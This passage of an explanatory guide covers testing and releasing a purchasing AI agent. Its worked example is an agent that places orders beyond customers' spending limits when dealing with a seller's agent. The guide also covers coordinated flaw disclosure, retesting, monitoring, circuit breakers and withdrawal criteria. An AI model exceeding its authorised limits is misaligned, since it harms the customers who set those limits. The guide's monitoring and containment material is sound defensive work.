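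The developer also needs to run the version now in service through the same 100 cases to see whether it has the same fault. If it does, keeping it in service for another month won't prevent any unauthorised orders. But that is a poor reason to release the new version with the fault if the repair is easy.

### Six ways to respond

| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | Nobody encounters the new version's faults in the meantime | Customers wait, perhaps with an old version that is no safer |
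| Fix the agent | Removes the cause for every customer | The repaired agent needs new tests |
| Limit its powers or counterparties | Works at once, even if nobody understands the cause | Customers lose some of the benefit, and a blocked seller loses trade |
| Require human approval | A person may catch failures that nobody predicted | It is slow, and tired reviewers approve bad orders |
| Warn deployers | Cheap, and deployers know their own business | Many will ignore it, and it does little for outsiders |
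| Release with monitoring | Real use reveals what the tests missed | Real people suffer the first failures |

The best choice is to fix the purchasing agent so that it checks the current limit before it places an order or asks a seller to hold stock, since seller 7's agent treats a hold request as an order. If 100 new runs of the same scenario produce no failures, the true rate is probably no higher than 3 per cent, or three orders a day, which is within the developer's limit for such failures. A thousand clean runs would lower that upper bound to one order every three days. The developer then has to test with the other nine sellers again, in case the fix causes new trouble. A seller's agent might, for example, withdraw its offer during the pause added by the check.

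Until the repair is ready, a restriction can prevent the harm. Blocking seller 7 would stop 10,000 deals a day to avoid 12 bad ones. Under a narrower rule, the agent would drop all its open negotiations and start again whenever a customer changes a limit. This would affect only about 100 of its deals with seller 7 a day. Reid and colleagues point out that restricting what an agent can do makes it easier to control but less useful for general work, so it makes sense to choose the narrowest restriction that prevents the harm.

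Human approval suits large or irreversible orders better than routine ones. If a person took two minutes over each of the 10,000 deals, the work would occupy 42 people full time. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and adding known bad cases to the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. Approval could also fail here if the agent asked for it only before placing an order, because nobody would review its requests to hold stock.

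A warning such as "cancel open negotiations with seller 7 before you lower a limit" is worth sending, but if half the customers ignored it, six unauthorised orders a day would remain. Monitoring works best with a gradual release. If the developer started with 1 per cent of seller 7's deals, or 100 a day, a fault that affected 4 per cent of ordinary deals would almost certainly appear on the first day. A fault that occurred 12 times in 10,000 deals would appear about once in eight days, so the developer could not rule it out after a week without seeing it.

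The developer should therefore repair the agent, test it again, and release it gradually with a warning. If the failures had been spread across ordinary deals with no known cause, no narrow restriction would have helped, and the developer would have had to delay the release or block seller 7.

### Who should repair the combination

Seller 7's developer could also have prevented the 12 failures by changing how its agent handles requests to hold stock. One possible rule is that the later entrant must adapt, because it is about to change a market that worked without it and can still delay its release. But if both companies release six versions a year, each will be the later entrant about half the time. The rule would also protect faulty behavior, since seller 7's agent could go on turning hold requests into orders just because it entered the market first.

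Another rule assigns the repair to whoever can make it most cheaply, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose that checking the limit would cost the purchasing agent's developer $20,000, while seller 7's repair would cost its developer $50,000. The purchasing agent's developer should then act. But if seven other purchasing agents have the same problem with seller 7, repairing all eight would cost $160,000, and seller 7's repair becomes the cheaper one. The rule is therefore reliable only if somebody finds out who else is affected.

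The company that makes the repair doesn't have to pay for it. In *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development* (1972), a property developer had extended a retirement town towards an existing cattle feedlot, and residents complained about the flies and the smell. Arizona's Supreme Court ordered the feedlot to move or close, but made the property developer cover the cost because it had brought people to the nuisance. Two AI companies could agree to do something similar without going to court.

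In the purchasing agent's case, both companies should repair their agents. An agent that overlooks a lowered limit will probably exceed it with other sellers too, and an agent that turns requests into orders will do the same to other buyers. The company about to release has to act first, if only with a temporary restriction, because it can stop the harm before it starts. When one repair would be enough, the companies can then work out who can make it more cheaply.

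The company that makes a change should do most of the retesting, because it knows what is changing and can postpone the change. When seller 7's developer prepares an update, it should test the new version against the main purchasing agents and send their developers the version number and the results. The purchasing agent's developer should still run some tests of its own, because seller 7 earns money from orders that exceed a customer's limit, which gives seller 7's developer less reason to look for them.

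### Telling a competitor about a fault

Software companies have an established routine for reporting each other's flaws, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, and the two agree on an embargo, a period in which neither will publish. The vendor prepares a fix, and then the flaw becomes public. A coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, can help if many companies are involved or they don't trust each other. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a standard.

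Temporary secrecy makes sense for seller 7's fault too, because a public description would show dishonest sellers how to turn requests into orders. But if the agent were already in use and placing 12 unauthorised orders a day, it would place 540 during a 45-day wait. The developer should therefore restrict its own agent immediately, and it can tell customers how to avoid the fault without explaining how a seller could exploit it. The *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, include limited publication before a repair among their examples.

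The report to seller 7's developer should include the versions of both agents, the number of runs, the transcripts of the failures, and how the purchasing agent contributed to them. It should leave out launch plans and real prices, because competitors may not be allowed to share them.

Developers may struggle to find the right place to send the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Four belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each accepts reports only about its owner's products. Three of these four are for security vulnerabilities and the other is for safety incidents, so none is well suited to reporting a misunderstanding between two companies' agents. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already proposed a disclosure process for flaws that are not security vulnerabilities.

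Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form, also called FLARE-AI, that accepts any kind of flaw and can send one report to several developers, databases and coordinators. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, these reports can go to CERT/CC, whose experts can arrange disclosure among the affected companies. Longpre and colleagues have tried prototypes with security researchers but leave it to future work to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

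A competitor's product may also have the same fault. If the purchasing agent's failure to recheck limits came from a widely used software component, rival purchasing agents probably share it. The developer might prefer to say nothing and let its rivals' customers discover the problem. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that label each report, so that a company can subscribe to the labels for its own systems. A report about a combination of systems would need a label for each one.

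Telling more companies makes a leak more likely. If each has a 3 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that the secret gets out is 6 per cent with two companies and 46 per cent with twenty. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* therefore advises considering a shorter embargo when many companies are involved.

Under the same CERT/CC guidance, seller 7's developer counts as unresponsive if it has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and the agreed publication date has passed. If the two sides never agreed on a date, at least six weeks must have passed since the developer's last reply. The reporter can then ask a coordinator for help or publish the flaw, preferably sending the developer a copy a few days before publication. If the developer refuses to act, the reporter no longer has to wait. If it is cooperating and has a good reason for the delay, extending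 the embargo may be better.

Publication won't fix seller 7's agent, so the purchasing agent's developer should keep its own protection in place. The two companies may disagree about which of them is at fault. CERT/CC publishes statements from vendors who disagree with its assessment, and a coordinator of AI reports could do the same.

### Why a passed test expires

Ten sellers that each update their agents six times a year make 60 changes a year in total, or about one every six days. If the updates come at random times, a two-week round of tests has about a 10 per cent chance of finishing before any seller changes its agent.

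| When the developer retests | Runs a year | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All ten sellers after every change | 60 × 5,000 = 300,000 | Effects between sellers |
| Only the changed seller | 60 × 500 = 30,000 | Effects between sellers, and unannounced changes |
| The changed seller, plus the full plan before each of its own six releases | 30,000 + 6 × 14,500 = 117,000 | Effects between sellers that begin after its latest release |

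Repeating all 5,000 runs whenever one seller's agent changes is mostly wasteful, because the other nine are the same as before. It also wouldn't reveal effects that need three or more systems, since each run involves only one seller. The full plan includes groups of three, and the developer needs to test widely before its own releases anyway, because a new version of the purchasing agent changes its dealings with every seller.

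Sellers may not announce their updates, so the developer could repeat the same ten negotiations with each seller every week, for a total of 5,200 runs a year. This would quickly reveal a new opening price or a change in tone, but probably not a failure that happens once in 200 deals. New sellers will also arrive, and the agent could start with a low spending cap for each one until the developer has tested that seller.

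Releasing an agent can make its test results out of date, even if nobody else deliberately updates anything. Reid and colleagues explain that deploying agents in an environment helps create the conditions a later test would have to reproduce. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts any offer at least 5 per cent below the list price, and in testing seller 7's agent usually offered an 8 per cent discount. If seller 7's agent learns from past deals, it may soon offer only 5 per cent, and customers will pay more than the test predicted. Testing against sellers that learn can give some warning of this.

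Besides updating the test environment, Reid and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour. If the purchasing agent starts accepting far more first offers in a fixed test, the agent has changed, whatever has happened in the market.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Whether or not the law requires monitoring, the developer should count the same failures after release as it did in the test. Suppose it expects up to three unauthorised orders a day after the repair and sets an alarm to go off at eight or more. If the true rate is three, a false alarm will occur about once every 12 weeks. If the rate returns to 12, the alarm has a 91 per cent chance of going off on the first day.

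The developer should also count the orders that the new check blocks. A jump from 12 to 60 a day would mean something had changed, even if no customer had lost money. Other useful signals are cancellations, disputes, deadlocks, the prices that other buyers pay, and sudden rushes to one seller. The developer needs separate figures for each seller. If the ten sellers have equal numbers of deals and the deadlock rate rises from 2 to 12 per cent with one seller but stays at 2 per cent with the rest, the overall rate rises only to 3 per cent.

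Some problems can be seen only by looking at the whole market. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations sharing a market should pool monitoring data and use automatic circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when a measure passes a threshold. For shared resources, they advise keeping the threshold secret so that agents can't exploit it. The Cooperative AI Foundation also calls for automated containment that can respond as fast as AI systems act. A person might take an hour to read an alert and act on it, and in that time the purchasing agent would complete about 417 deals with seller 7 alone.

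Sharing incidents can save other companies from discovering the same fault through their own customers. Reid and colleagues note that the general-purpose public databases record harms only once they are public, so they miss many of the subtler failures that companies find internally. A short report to the other participants in a market, describing the versions involved, the failure and the repair, would help fill that gap.

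The developer should also decide before release what would make it withdraw the agent. If a fault occurs with only one seller, suspending deals with that seller may be enough. Withdrawal is better if the fault appears with several sellers, if it causes serious, irreversible losses, or if the developer loses access to the records it needs to count failures. Serious harm to outsiders should count as much as harm to customers.

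Going back to the previous version may not be safe, because its test results are out of date too. If seller 7 has updated its agent three times since those tests, the developer may not know how the old version would deal with it. The developer should keep testing the version it would return to. It also needs a plan for unfinished negotiations, or a seller may keep 50 laptops reserved for a buyer that never replies.

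### Judging whether the testing was adequate

A customer, insurer or regulator can rarely repeat a developer's tests but can ask to see the records. They should judge the testing by the access the developer had. A developer that could rent the model behind seller 7's agent but couldn't test the finished product should show what it learned from the model, how it asked for more access, and what it did about the remaining risk. The number of runs alone is a poor measure of the testing, since 60,000 runs against copies of the developer's own agent may reveal less than 500 runs against a system its customers will meet.

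1. Did the developer identify the main systems its agent would meet, and give reasons for leaving others out?
2. Did it use the best access it could reasonably get, and keep a record of any requests that competitors refused?
3. If it used stand-ins, did it check them against real behaviour?
4. Did the systems interact, in enough independent runs to detect the failure rates that matter?
5. Did it measure harm to counterparties and outsiders as well as to its own customers?
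6. Did it set its limits for release before seeing the results, and keep to them?
7. Did it repair or restrict what failed, and test the agent again afterwards?
8. Did it tell deployers and the makers of the other affected systems?
9. Do the results cover the versions now in use, and does it know what will trigger the next test?
10. Can somebody detect a failure and stop the agent in time, and have they practised doing so?
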